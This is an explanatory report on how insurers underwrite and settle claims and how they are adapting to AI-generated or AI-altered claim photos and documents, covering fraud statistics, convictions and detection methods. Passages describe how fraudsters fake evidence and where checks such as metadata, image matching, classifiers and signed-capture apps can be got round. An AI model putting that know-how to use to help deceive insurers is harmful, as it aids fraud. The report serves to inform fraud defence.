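# How insurers are adapting underwriting and claims to generative AI

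## How insurers price a risk and settle a claim

Insurance is a contract that transfers risk. A person or business pays a fixed premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. Businesses buy cover against fires, thefts, lawsuits and injuries to workers, either by choice or because a law, landlord or client requires it. The insurer's work has two parts. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Claims handling means finding out, after a loss, what happened and how much the insurer owes.

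Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has complicated both pricing and claims. Business customers now rely on AI systems whose mistakes insurers never priced into their older policies, and a claimant with a phone can produce a convincing picture of damage that never happened. Insurers have mostly responded with tools they already had, nearly all of which appear in an ordinary business policy.

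### One restaurant, one policy year

This example uses a fictional restaurant with $1 million in yearly sales. Its dollar figures are also invented, but the procedure follows *Commercial Insurance* (2024), a California Department of Insurance guide for business owners.

The restaurant owner first sees a broker or agent, who asks what the business does and what could go wrong there, reads any policy it already has, and helps with the application. The questions include the size of the building, whether it has sprinklers, its yearly sales and any past claims. An underwriter then checks the answers against other sources and accepts the restaurant, turns it down or offers changed terms. If the owner lied to hide a fact that would have made the insurer refuse, the insurer may rescind the policy, which means cancelling it back to its first day and returning the premium.

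An insurance premium is the insurer's rate multiplied by the customer's exposure, which measures the amount of business being insured. For liability cover, exposure may be floor area, payroll or gross sales, depending on the trade. If the rate for restaurants is $6 per $1,000 of sales, a restaurant with $1 million in sales owes $6,000. Underwriters then adjust the premium for the customer's claims record, usually over the past three years, for physical features of the premises, and for their own judgment of the risk. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month planning an insurance company for AI and talked to 15 people in the industry, concluded that insurers trust claims histories more than any other evidence, and that anyone selling cover without one will have a hard time.

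The deductible is the part of a loss that the restaurant pays itself, and a higher deductible brings a lower premium. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Liability policies usually also have a limit on total payments for the year, and once claims have used it up, the insurer pays nothing more until the next policy begins.

The endorsements come next. These are forms that attach to the policy and add, change or remove cover. Wording that removes a kind of loss, whether in an endorsement or in the main text, is an exclusion. The standard business liability policy covers every hazard within its general scope unless an exclusion removes it, and it extends automatically to activities the business takes up mid-year. Suppose the restaurant starts using an AI tool to write its advertisements partway through the year, and one of them libels the café next door. If the policy covers libel in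 advertising and contains no wording on AI, the owner has a fair argument that the insurer must pay. This is silent AI cover, which is cover for AI losses that exists only because the policy doesn't mention AI.

In September a fire breaks out in the kitchen. It ruins equipment worth $60,000 and shuts the restaurant for two weeks, and a customer breaks a wrist on the way out. The owner must tell the insurer promptly and leave any dealings with the injured customer to the insurer, because handling the claim alone would breach the contract. The owner will probably have to file a proof of loss for the equipment, which the DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking's *A Comprehensive Small Business Insurance Guide* describes as a sworn statement detailing the damage and requesting payment. An adjuster assesses the loss for the insurer. If the policy has a $5,000 deductible and a high enough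 limit, the insurer pays $55,000 for the equipment. The customer's injury falls under the liability policy, and the two lost weeks fall under business interruption cover, if the owner bought any.

Insurers refuse to pay when an exclusion applies, when the customer broke a condition of the policy, or when the claim is dishonest. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Debevoise, reports that many property policies contain a clause that voids the entire contract if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact or commits fraud in a claim. An owner who really had a fire but doubled the list of ruined equipment could therefore lose the valid part of the claim too. In practice, according to the briefing, insurers often pay the undisputed part and deny the rest unless the evidence of fraud is strong. Wrongly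 refusing the whole claim can lead to a lawsuit for bad faith, and perhaps the regulator's attention.

At renewal, the fire is part of the restaurant's record, and the premium probably rises. The insurer's loss-control staff may also visit and suggest changes to the kitchen.

### Why the insurer can afford it

The restaurant pays a few thousand dollars a year and could cause a loss a hundred times larger. Insurers can take on this risk because they hold many policies. Say an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It should expect ten losses a year, or $10 million, which is $10,000 per policy. It then adds its costs and a margin, which is partly profit and partly a cushion for years with more than ten losses.

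Suppose the insurer has $13,000 per policy left for claims after its costs, or $13 million across 1,000 policies. Thirteen losses would use that up, and a fourteenth would leave it short. If losses are independent, the chance of fourteen or more in a year is about 13%. With 10,000 policies at the same price, the insurer can absorb 130 losses against an expected 100, and the chance of exceeding that falls well below 1%. Each policy is as risky as before, but the total is more predictable, so a large insurer can hold a smaller cushion per policy and charge less. These figures don't hold if one cause hits many customers together, because the losses are then no longer independent.

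Insurers widen the pool further by buying their own insurance from reinsurers, which take a share of the premiums and pay a share of the losses. Some firms that sell policies, called managing general agents, keep almost no risk. They design, price and sell cover, while a reinsurer or another insurer funds the claims. Flo and Rudolf meant to start that way, but they learned that a new firm typically needs 6 to 24 months to sign up a reinsurer, found none willing to work with them, and dropped the plan. If reinsurers are cautious about a new kind of risk, cover for it may never be offered.

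### Moral hazard and adverse selection

The 1% in the example is not a fact of nature. It depends on who buys the policies and on how they behave afterwards.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. If the insurer offers every business the same policy for a little over $13,000, a careful business that knows its chance of loss is 0.2% has an expected loss of $2,000 and will find the price too high. A business that knows its chance is 3% has an expected loss of $30,000 and will buy. If only businesses like the second one buy, the insurer should expect thirty losses from its 1,000 policies instead of ten. The problem is worse when customers know much more about their risks than the insurer does, which is one reason Flo and Rudolf ruled out the leading AI developers as customers.

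Moral hazard arises once the contract is in force. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines it as the reduced incentive to take care when risk passes to an insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though it did not fund the paper. According to Trout, the size of the problem depends mainly on the policy's limit. A restaurant with full fire cover has less reason to clean its extractor hood than one that would bear the whole loss.

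Insurers have a fairly settled set of defences:

- Deductibles leave the customer with part of every loss, and so with a reason to avoid it.
- Risk-based premiums charge the careless more, which discourages carelessness and also keeps careful customers from leaving.
- Conditions make cover depend on certain precautions, such as a working alarm.
- Inspection, before the sale or during the policy, tests whether the customer's answers are true.
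- Refusal, either to insure at all or to pay a claim after a breach of the terms, gives the other four their force.

An economist would see these tools as protecting the insurer's margin, but most of them are also rules, monitoring and penalties that a safety regulator would recognise. Trout and other scholars debate whether the tools do enough good to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, and the answer varies by industry.

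Deductibles and premiums work even when the insurer sees little of what the customer does, but conditions, inspection and refusal all need evidence. An insurer that cannot tell whether the restaurant had a working alarm, or whether the fire ruined six ovens or three, can use only deductibles and premiums, which are less precise.

### The policies a business buys, and who oversees them

The DC guide suggests fourteen kinds of cover for a restaurant, including food spoilage. Four types of business policy matter most for AI. Commercial general liability, the standard policy, covers injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties. Professional liability, also known as errors and omissions, covers claims that a business made negligent mistakes in its professional services. Cyber insurance covers the cost of hacking and data breaches, both the business's own expenses and claims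 by people whose data leaked. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders when someone sues them personally over how they ran it.

Who pays for a loss can depend on whether the policy goes by the date of the injury or the date of the claim. An occurrence policy, the usual form for general liability, covers an injury that happened during the policy year even if the lawsuit arrives two years later. A claims-made policy, common for professional liability, covers only claims made while it is in force. An insurer that wrote occurrence policies before it considered AI may therefore receive claims for AI losses under those policies long after it has changed its wording.

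In the United States, the states do most of the insurance regulation, each through an insurance commissioner or equivalent official. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, for example, licenses insurers and brokers, examines their finances, reviews policies and rates, and handles complaints. If a licensed insurer fails, a guaranty fund partly protects its customers. Unusual or dangerous risks often go to the surplus lines market, where insurers are not licensed in the state and have more freedom over price and policy wording. In California, a business can use that market after three licensed insurers have refused it, but it then loses the guaranty fund's protection. Companies can also form a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent.

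### From the inspector's visit to the phone photo

Adjusters long settled claims by inspecting the damage in person, and car insurers were among the first to move away from this. Matt Winter, then president of the large American insurer Allstate, complained about the "windshield time" adjusters wasted driving to inspections and body shops. Claims Journal (2017) reported that by mid-2017 about half of the drivable cars in Allstate's claims went through QuickFoto, an app customers used to photograph the damage themselves. Settling these claims took 24 hours, down from five to seven days. Allstate closed many of its drive-in inspection centres and needed fewer field adjusters. It checked quality through second reviews and some in-person visits.

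Other insurers also began to rely on customers' photos. Insurance Journal's *How Insurers Are Digitizing Claims with Apps, Photos, Videos, E-Payments and More* (2019) reports that Farmers was settling 95% of its claims for written-off cars from photos alone. In 2020 the pandemic kept adjusters at home, and CCC (2020), which supplies claims software to insurers, reported that photo estimates were growing at a record pace. CollisionWeek's *CCC Extends Mobile, AI Capabilities to Deliver Virtual Vehicle Inspection Solution* (2020) describes an app that customers use to photograph their cars for the underwriter, typically in five minutes, so that the insurer has a record of existing damage. If the insurer also relies on the customer's photos after a loss, it has no pictures of its own.

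Many cars are still inspected in person. CCC's *Crash Course 2026* (2026) reports that photos accounted for 26.4% of inspections of repairable cars in the United States in 2025, compared with 16.5% for insurers' own staff. The largest share, 46.7%, went through repair shops in insurers' networks, where a mechanic can examine the car. Staff appraisers still handle more write-offs than anyone else, so Farmers' 95% was not typical of the industry. Repair shops often correct photo estimates once they start work, but no shop checks the estimate if the claimant takes the money and never books the repair.

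Insurers have been slower to handle home claims digitally than car claims. According to USAA's *Inspection FAQ*, smartphone photos can be enough for some claims, and the adjuster decides which. Customers are also more hesitant about property claims. In J.D. Power's *Navigating Digital Claims*, nearly half of younger people were fully comfortable handling a car claim digitally, but fewer than 40% were fully comfortable handling a property claim that way.

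Insurers still accept photos for smaller claims because inspections are expensive. Jon Bethell of the broker Verlingue told Insurance Times that in Britain a loss adjuster will always attend a high-value claim, but that sending an inspector to every £2,000 claim is not economically viable. If a visit costs £150, inspecting every such claim pays for itself only if inspectors find that more than about one in thirteen is wholly false. Insurers could reasonably assume the share was lower when faking a photo of a flooded living room took skill. Image generators remove the need for skill, while visits cost as much as before.

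Insurers thus face two questions. The first is how to keep paying honest claims quickly when a photo, receipt or recording no longer proves much by itself. The second is whether premiums, conditions and inspections, which give a restaurant owner reasons to prevent a fire, can also make AI use safer among deployers, the organizations that use AI systems in their own work or products.

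## AI-altered evidence in insurance claims: Admiral, Aviva and Allianz

In April 2026 Admiral, a Cardiff insurer that sells car, home and travel cover, published a list of doctored pictures that customers had recently sent with their claims. One customer had used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged, and another had edited a different number plate onto a damaged car to claim for it twice. Others had used Photoshop to add damage to the rear of a vehicle and to a pair of designer shoes, and one claim for damaged luggage included photos from the internet. The press release, Admiral Group's *The White Lie Effect* (2026), describes all five as "AI-doctored or digitally altered", but only the watch picture was clearly altered with AI.

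People faked claim photos long before image generators existed. A shallowfake is a real image altered with ordinary editing software, while a deepfake gets its false content from AI. Synthetic evidence is the wider term for any photo, video, recording or document made or altered with AI and offered as proof of a claim. Shallowfakes and deepfakes are hard to tell apart in practice, because Photoshop has had generative tools since 2023 and a claims handler looking at a photo of a dented bumper usually can't tell which tool the customer used. Many of the altered images Admiral sees are amateurish, but the company reports that AI is making some more realistic.

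### What claimants fake

Fraudsters can use AI-generated images to support a claim for something that never happened. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, reported a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters fabricate accident scenes and damage. It gave no count and described no individual AI case. In the United States, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* describes entire claim packages in which the damage photos, repair invoices and contractor's assessment agree with one another, and the lighting and weather suit the particular house. It names no case either. Bethell, the broker who spoke to Insurance Times, described photographing a living room and asking an AI tool to add a leak and a cracked roof, but only as an illustration. The published cases don't show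 whether wholly generated claims are still rare or insurers are missing most of them.

Edits to real photos are better documented, and they may be safer for a fraudster because most of the image is genuine. The watch exists, the customer may well own it, and the room behind it is the customer's own, so only the scratch is false. The same is true of Admiral's shoes, where only the damage is false. The case of the car with two number plates differs because the damage was real but was attributed to the wrong car.

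Forged paperwork gives a claims handler even less to look at than a photo. Bethell thought that if every claim at a large insurer included a fake AI receipt, the receipts would get through because the claims teams are so busy. Older forgeries often contained silly mistakes. Aviva's *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (2025) includes a claim for a phone and watch whose photos came from the web, and a photoshopped document dated 31 November, an impossible date that a chatbot would probably have avoided.

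Fraud in Aviva's home insurance rose 15% in 2025. Customers often exaggerated the damage, the repairs or the value of their belongings in otherwise legitimate claims. When Aviva finds fraud, it rejects the entire claim.

Some claimants may make a false claim without knowing it. Suppose a traveller loses a suitcase and asks a chatbot to write the claim letter. She mentions a camera, and the draft describes a nearly new camera in its original case, because claim letters usually contain such details. If she signs it without correcting it, she has overstated her loss. In November 2026, Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa, warned that AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud (Hughes, 2026, *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*). A day later, an editor's column, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026), called on both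 insurers and technology providers to act.

For its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), Verisk, a data company that sells anti-fraud tools to insurers, asked 1,000 American adults which changes to a claim photo were acceptable. Adjusting brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see was acceptable to 52%, and repairing a blurry photo to 41%. AI tools sharpen a blurry dent by inventing plausible detail, so even this harmless-sounding repair can give the insurer a picture with details the camera did not record. Verisk also surveyed 300 American claims professionals, and 53% of them believed that at least half of the customers who alter photos or documents don't realise it may count as fraud. In Admiral's British survey, 27% of people did not know what counts as insurance fraud and thought that exaggerating a claim, for example, was legal.

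Matt Gilham, who runs a fraud consultancy, told Insurance Times of another emerging risk, that dishonest claimants will dismiss an insurer's genuine digital evidence as AI-made. Insurers rely heavily on such evidence. Dashcam footage exposed a moped rider who had deliberately ridden into an Aviva customer's stationary car. It also exposed a person who claimed injuries for themselves and their mother after an accident involving an Admiral customer, although their car had been empty.

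### What the British totals count

Neither these cases nor the sums reported with them show how common AI fakery is. Admiral and Aviva published fraud totals for 2025 alongside their warnings about AI. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that Zurich announced its own record in November 2026. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, released figures for the whole market in October, which Actuarial Post reproduces in *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*.

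| Insurer or body | Period | Detected fraud | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral, from Admiral Group | 2025 | £86.8 million, up 71% from £50.9 million | All detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims |
| Aviva, from Aviva | 2025 | £233 million, more than 18,400 claims | All suspect claims, for the first time including Direct Line brands |
| Zurich, from Simms | 12 months to autumn 2026 | £109.3 million, 4,359 claims | Bogus casualty, motor and property claims |
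| ABI, from Actuarial Post | 2025 | £1.34 billion, 93,900 claims | All detected claims fraud across the industry |

Admiral, Aviva and the ABI don't give the share of their totals that involved AI. The ABI's categories would make a share hard to work out, because they sort fraud by what the claimant lied about. Exaggerated loss, the most common type with 26,900 cases in 2025, includes both a driver who adds a dent to a photo with an AI tool and one who gets a garage to pad the bill. Contrived incidents, which rose 30% to about 5,600 cases, would presumably include both AI-generated accidents and real crashes that drivers stage.

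Admiral credits its 71% rise in detected fraud partly to people exaggerating their claims and partly to its own better detection, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed. If customers had attempted £200 million of fraud in both years, and Admiral had caught 25% of it in 2024 and 43% in 2025, it would have reported roughly the totals it did. Better AI fakes would push the figure down, because an insurer that falls for a fake records an ordinary paid claim.

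Aviva's £233 million total is hard to compare with its earlier figures because it is the first to include Direct Line, another large British insurer, which Aviva bought in July 2025. For the first half of 2025, before it began adding in Direct Line's brands, Aviva reported over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth more than £60 million. Doubling that gives about 12,000 claims and £120 million for the year, well short of the 18,400 claims and £233 million it later reported. Some of the gap may come from a worse second half, but much of it is probably due to Direct Line. Aviva also changed its wording from "fraudulent" claims to "suspect" ones, and it doesn't explain whether a claim for £5,000 of real damage and £3,000 of invented damage adds £3,000 or £8,000 to the total.

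The growth figures that exclude Direct Line are more useful, and they mostly reflect fraud that needs no AI. The value of detected motor fraud rose 39%, which Aviva attributes to more high-value attempts to inflate claims. Fraudsters were moving from staged collisions to exaggerating vehicle damage, repair costs, credit hire (a replacement car on credit, which the other driver's insurer later pays for) and injuries. Inflated loss of earnings, rehabilitation costs and injury claims drove a 32% rise in the value of detected liability fraud, while the number of cases stayed roughly steady. A forged payslip may support some of those claims, but AI-generated images are of little use for exaggerating an injury such as a sore neck.

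The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The summary for one entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), attributes over £230 million in fraudulent claims to fraudsters' use of AI tools. But that figure covers all the fraud Aviva detected, including crash-for-cash gangs. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and cautions that it is not the organisation's official view.

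The best-known growth figure for doctored evidence comes from Allianz, which reported a 300% increase in doctored claims photos between 2022 and 2023, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Deepfakes put insurers in deep water*. This figure is more relevant than the totals because it counts altered images and leaves out staged crashes. But the percentage doesn't show how many photos were doctored, since a rise from 50 cases to 200 and a rise from 5,000 to 20,000 are both 300%. Many of the photos were probably shallowfakes, because image generators first reached the general public in 2022. The figure is also about three years old, so it is weak evidence of how today's image models have affected claims. Insurance Times has since put Allianz's fraud cases for 2025 at over 34,000, but that count covers fraud in general and may include false applications as well as claims.

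The ABI's figures, which cover the most claims, don't show an obvious wave of AI fraud. Across the market, detected cases fell 2.7% between 2024 and 2025, while their total value rose 14% and the average reached £14,300, the second-highest on record. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, took this as a sign that fraudsters were going after larger sums. If generative AI had made faking evidence easier, the number of cases should have risen and the average value fallen, because more people should have tried it, mainly on small claims, where insurers pay on photos and documents without sending anyone to inspect.

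Travel insurance is the exception. Detected cases rose 85% to 4,500 but their value rose only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. Travel claims depend on receipts, medical notes and photos of luggage, and sending someone abroad to check a £1,900 claim would cost too much. Easily made fakes would produce roughly this pattern, but so would closer checking of small travel claims. Travel also makes up under 1% of detected claims fraud by value. In property insurance, where generated photos of flooded rooms would appear, detected cases fell 6.2% to 17,700 and the average rose to a record £11,400.

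The ABI's 2024 fraud figures differ between its releases, so comparisons between years need care. *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* put the 2024 total at £1.16 billion and 98,400 cases. The later release gives £1.18 billion for the same year and reports a 2.7% fall to 93,900 cases, which implies about 96,500 cases in 2024. Comparing 98,400 with 93,900 gives a fall of nearly 5%, most of which is real change and the rest revision.

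All these figures exclude undetected fraud. Simon Klust, who heads the police unit for insurance fraud in London, said the ABI's total was probably "just the tip of the iceberg". Two-thirds of the claims professionals in Verisk's survey thought that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often, though they could only estimate this. Gilham told Insurance Times that nobody consistently measures how often fraudulent evidence, particularly documents, turns up. An insurer could get a better estimate by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of paid claims and counting the fakes. That would cost money and annoy honest customers, and publishing the result would reveal how often the insurer is deceived.

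### Estimates from the United States and Australia

The reinsurer Gen Re estimates that American cases of "AI-enhanced" insurance fraud rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025, according to an article in Insurance Thought Leadership. *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Gen Re produced its analysis with the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body that investigates fraud. The Insurance Thought Leadership article doesn't explain how Gen Re made the estimate or what "AI-enhanced" covers.

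The United States has about five times Britain's population, so 80,000 American cases would correspond to about 16,000 British ones, or one in six of all the fraudulent claims British insurers detected in 2025. British fraud teams should have noticed a new kind of fraud on that scale, yet their overall count fell that year. The American figure is still possible, especially if many of the cases are estimates of fraud that nobody caught. The starting figure for 2022 is also odd, because few people had used an image generator by then. If the true number was anywhere near 20,000, the definition must include quite ordinary software.

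The larger American figure of $308.6 billion a year, often cited in this context, is the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's estimate of the cost of all insurance fraud, not a measure of fraud involving generative AI. It comes from a study published in 2022. Property and casualty insurance, which covers cars, homes and business liability, accounts for roughly $45 billion of it.

The other percentages in circulation come from a Verisk survey, whose method is public. From December 2025 through January 2026, Verisk surveyed 300 claims professionals at manager level or above who worked for property and casualty insurers, life insurers, reinsurers and outside claims administrators. Of these, 98% agreed that AI-powered editing tools are driving a rise in digital media fraud, and 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation.

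The 99% figure is a share of the people surveyed, several of whom may work for the same company, although trade articles report it as "99% of insurers". Respondents were asked whether they had come across a "manipulated or AI-altered" document, so a manager who has seen one in a career gives the same answer as a manager who sees ten a day. The phrase also covers documents altered without AI. The result is good reason to believe that altered documents turn up almost everywhere, but it is not evidence of what share of claims contain one. More informatively, 76% thought submissions had become more sophisticated over the past year, though this is still an impression, and the company that gathered the responses sells anti-fraud software.

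In the consumer half of the survey, 36% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to break an insurer's rules by slightly editing a photo or document to support a claim. The share was 55% among Gen Z, 49% among millennials, 28% among Gen X and 12% among baby boomers. When asked about specific offences, only 15% of respondents found it acceptable to edit a photo to exaggerate damage, and 13% to create a photo of damage that never occurred.

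People answering a hypothetical survey question don't face the risk of prosecution that comes with filing a false claim, so these numbers can't serve as a forecast. But the age gap deserves attention if it persists as younger customers come to hold more of the policies. Verisk also found that 41% of consumers knew someone who had made money, or tried to, by altering or faking a picture, video or document with AI. The examples in that question included product returns and online sales, so the figure covers much more than insurance.

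Australian insurers describe a similar problem. They admit that their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, and they have begun to respond jointly, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). Sharing suspicious media matters because a fraudster can send the same fake to several companies. In the American survey, only 27% of claims professionals rated the industry's sharing as strong and highly effective.

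### Convictions for false claims

Few false claims reach court, which limits court cases as a source, although prosecutors have to prove what happened and surveys don't. Aviva counted more than 37 years of custodial and suspended sentences in 2025 across all its brands, for the most serious offences. Even if sentences averaged only six months, that is about 75 people, compared with 18,400 suspect claims in the same year. Insurers more often refuse the claim, cancel the policy and put the customer on the Insurance Fraud Register, an industry database that makes it very hard to buy insurance.

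The convictions that insurers and police have publicised involve older methods. In September 2026 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced Daniel Thomas, a 46-year-old from Reading, to four and a half years in prison for false claims of more than £300,000 against three companies, including Direct Line Group and the Post Office. Insurance Edge's *Jail Time For Insurance Fraudster Who Claimed 300K* reports that Thomas claimed he and his family had caught salmonella and gastroenteritis at a resort in Antigua. He supported this with £45,000 of fabricated medical documents and invoices, as well as fake doctors, websites and treatment records. Another claim, for £150,000, described a road accident in Antigua and treatment that never took place. He also opened bank accounts and filed claims under false names.

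Thomas submitted his claims between October 2020 and February 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and the account of the case doesn't mention AI. He built a consistent set of false evidence by hand. A chatbot and an image generator could now produce most of the same documents in an afternoon, but not the bank accounts, or the Spanish passports that investigators found in his car. Those physical traces helped to convict him. The National Crime Agency discovered the fraud while investigating him for trying to sabotage a drugs trial, and a search of his home turned up the Antigua medical papers.

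Other publicised cases are cruder. Two sisters were part of a staged collision that led to £470,000 of inflated injury and credit hire claims. Video later showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene. The ABI's examples include a man who received 20 months for eight counts of fraud by false representation, after he used multiple identities to collect nearly £12,000 from fake home insurance claims. That offence requires proof that the defendant dishonestly made a false statement, so a prosecutor does not need to prove which software produced a picture, and the court record may not mention the software.

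Convictions also come long after the fraud. Thomas went to prison more than four and a half years after his last false claim. His case was unusually complicated, but if others take even half as long, the people who sent British insurers AI-generated crash scenes in 2025 will mostly reach court in 2027 or later.

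## How insurers check claims evidence for AI fakery

Insurers have to pay or refuse a claim within days or weeks, so they can't wait years for a court to decide whether a photo is real. For small claims, the evidence is usually what the customer uploaded. A photo may go through as many as eight checks, starting with software that reads the file and ending with a visit from an adjuster. The early checks cost very little, so an insurer can run them on every claim. The later ones take staff time, so insurers tend to save them for large or suspicious claims.

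### What the file and the records show

A phone photo's file contains metadata such as the date, the device, the software that last saved the file, and often the location. Claims-checking software compares these details with the claim. *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), a sales paper for Verisk's claims-checking product, gives an example: a photo submitted as evidence of yesterday's storm damage is suspect if it was taken six months ago in another state.

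Metadata is easy to change, though, and a screenshot of an old photo is a new file with a new date. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Accidents that never happened*, a study of motor fraud by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, warn that fraudsters can easily get around this check. Missing metadata proves little, because messaging apps and claims platforms often remove it, according to *How to detect AI-generated photos in insurance claims*, a guide by the software vendor Carpe. Some customers also remove it themselves, which 13% of the American consumers in Verisk's survey considered acceptable. A recorded date that contradicts the claim is therefore much stronger evidence than missing metadata.

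Digital documents have similar traces. According to Verisk (2025), software can compare the text of many documents and find a template used by several claimants, a repeated serial number, or an outdated tax figure. These checks work best against forgers who reuse old paperwork. But a chatbot can write a new invoice with the right tax each time, and a photo of a printed receipt contains no document data.

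Insurers can also search for earlier copies of a picture. Copies rarely match exactly, because apps compress and resize photos. One common method is perceptual hashing, which reduces a picture to a short code that barely changes when the picture is compressed or resized. The insurer compares the code with those of pictures on the web and in past claims. Verisk's shared collection holds more than 660 million images, and its contributors include five of the ten largest American insurers. Verisk's *The rising challenge of digital media fraud* describes a staged Segway accident in which the same damage photos, all from one Reddit post, turned up at six insurers within a month. Verisk also helped an insurer investigate an appraiser who had submitted 170 duplicate photos over two years, on claims that paid out more than $1 million.

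These are a vendor's accounts of its own successes, but a match is strong evidence because one photo can't show two separate crashes. Matching can't catch a newly generated picture, which has no earlier copy. A fraudster who used to send one downloaded photo to six insurers can now generate a different one for each.

Comparing a claim with other claims can expose fraud even if the image is flawless, because it checks the claimant's story rather than the image. The Dutch Association of Insurers' *Factsheet fraude verzekeraars 2025* describes a customer who claimed on his liability policy for expensive Cartier sunglasses, which he said he had borrowed from an acquaintance and lost in the sea. The insurers' shared database showed a travel insurance claim for the same sunglasses at another company. He had invented both claims, and an AI tool had generated the invoice.

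Repairs also let motor insurers check claims. Dutch car insurers, for example, often send customers to a particular garage, where a mechanic sees the car. Travel and home insurers may pay on an uploaded photo or receipt alone, as Niels van der Laan, a Milliman partner, points out in an interview for the Dutch Association of Insurers' *AI*. Record checks also produce innocent matches, such as when a traveller reports a stolen camera to both their home and travel insurers because both policies cover it. And they find nothing to contradict a first claim for an object that appears in no database.

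### Traces of editing and generation

Image forensics means looking for inconsistencies within a picture. A camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise, and saving a file as a JPEG leaves a regular grid of small blocks. If somebody pastes a dent onto a car door, the noise or the grid around the dent may differ from the rest. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that ordinary handling, such as compression, resizing and cropping, often removes the marks that forensic detectors need, and that the detectors often fail on image generators missing from their training data.

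Forensic software can also flag edits that aren't fraudulent. Many customers see nothing wrong with brightening a photo to show damage more clearly, and phones sharpen pictures automatically. After an alert, a claims handler still has to find out whether the change matters.

Developers train a classifier on large numbers of real and generated pictures so that it can score how likely a new picture is to be fake. The insurer chooses the score above which a claim gets a closer look. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest customers.

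*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI systems on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. On average, the ten visual classifiers caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real photos. One classifier's accuracy, with fakes and real photos weighted equally, fell from an average of 95% on eight earlier test collections to 61% on this one, where guessing would score 50%. General-purpose AI models did better, catching 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 6% of the real photos. The best, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged under 2%.

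For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the systems answered "real". Most systems also missed some small edits to images whose untouched originals they correctly accepted. One case in the collection is close to insurance fraud. Someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photo and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

Claims photos may be even harder to check, because some of the general-purpose models' success came from clues outside the image itself. Kimi-K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. A model has no such background knowledge about whether a private kitchen flooded. When Yu and colleagues cropped the surrounding posts out of 126 images, the share that GPT-5.6-sol caught fell from 62% to 34%.

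*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used pictures much closer to those in a claims file. It started with 200 real photos of the kind people submit in disputes, including dented cars, broken furniture and receipts. An AI model described each photo, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 fake counterparts. Four general-purpose models then judged all 1,400 images. None labeled a real photo as fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and only 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect. The models' stated confidence didn't help, since it was higher where they were less accurate.

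Even with no mistakes on 200 real photos, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrongly flagged customers in every 100,000 honest ones. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Every fake in the test was generated from scratch, whereas the best-documented British cases are edits to real photos, which the Yu results suggest are easy to miss.

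### Proving where a photo came from

An insurer can ask for proof that a photo is genuine instead of looking for signs that it is fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Verisk belongs to. A camera or app that follows the standard records how the picture was made, ties the record to the picture's exact contents, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone alters the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the contents and the record no longer match. A program that follows the standard adds a signed entry describing the edit.

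A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because a fraudster can photograph a fake image on a good screen, or dent a bumper with a hammer, and still get a valid signature. Insurers also can't treat every unsigned photo as suspect, because many older phones don't sign pictures and apps that strip metadata can remove the signature.

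Insurers can get some of the same assurance by controlling the camera. If the insurer's app takes the photo itself and refuses uploads from the phone's gallery, the claimant can't easily edit the picture, and the app can add the time and place. Van der Laan suggests using such an app, asking for video, and using data from the car to show how the damage happened. Debevoise recommends photos from several angles and distances with a reference object for scale, and live video calls in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the phone. Faking a dent throughout a live call is much harder than faking it in one photo, because the dent has to stay consistent in views that nobody prepared.

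A fraudster can still point the app at a screen, or use a modified phone that feeds it a prepared video. The app also can't photograph lost or stolen goods, so claims for them depend on receipts and shared records.

Van der Laan thinks the bigger risk in the Dutch market may come when a customer buys the policy. A driver could use AI to make a badly damaged car look new in photos, buy comprehensive cover, and claim for the damage later. The claim photo would then pass every test, because the damage is real. Some insurers already ask new customers for photos, and a live capture app is just as useful for these as for claims.

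### How well people spot fakes

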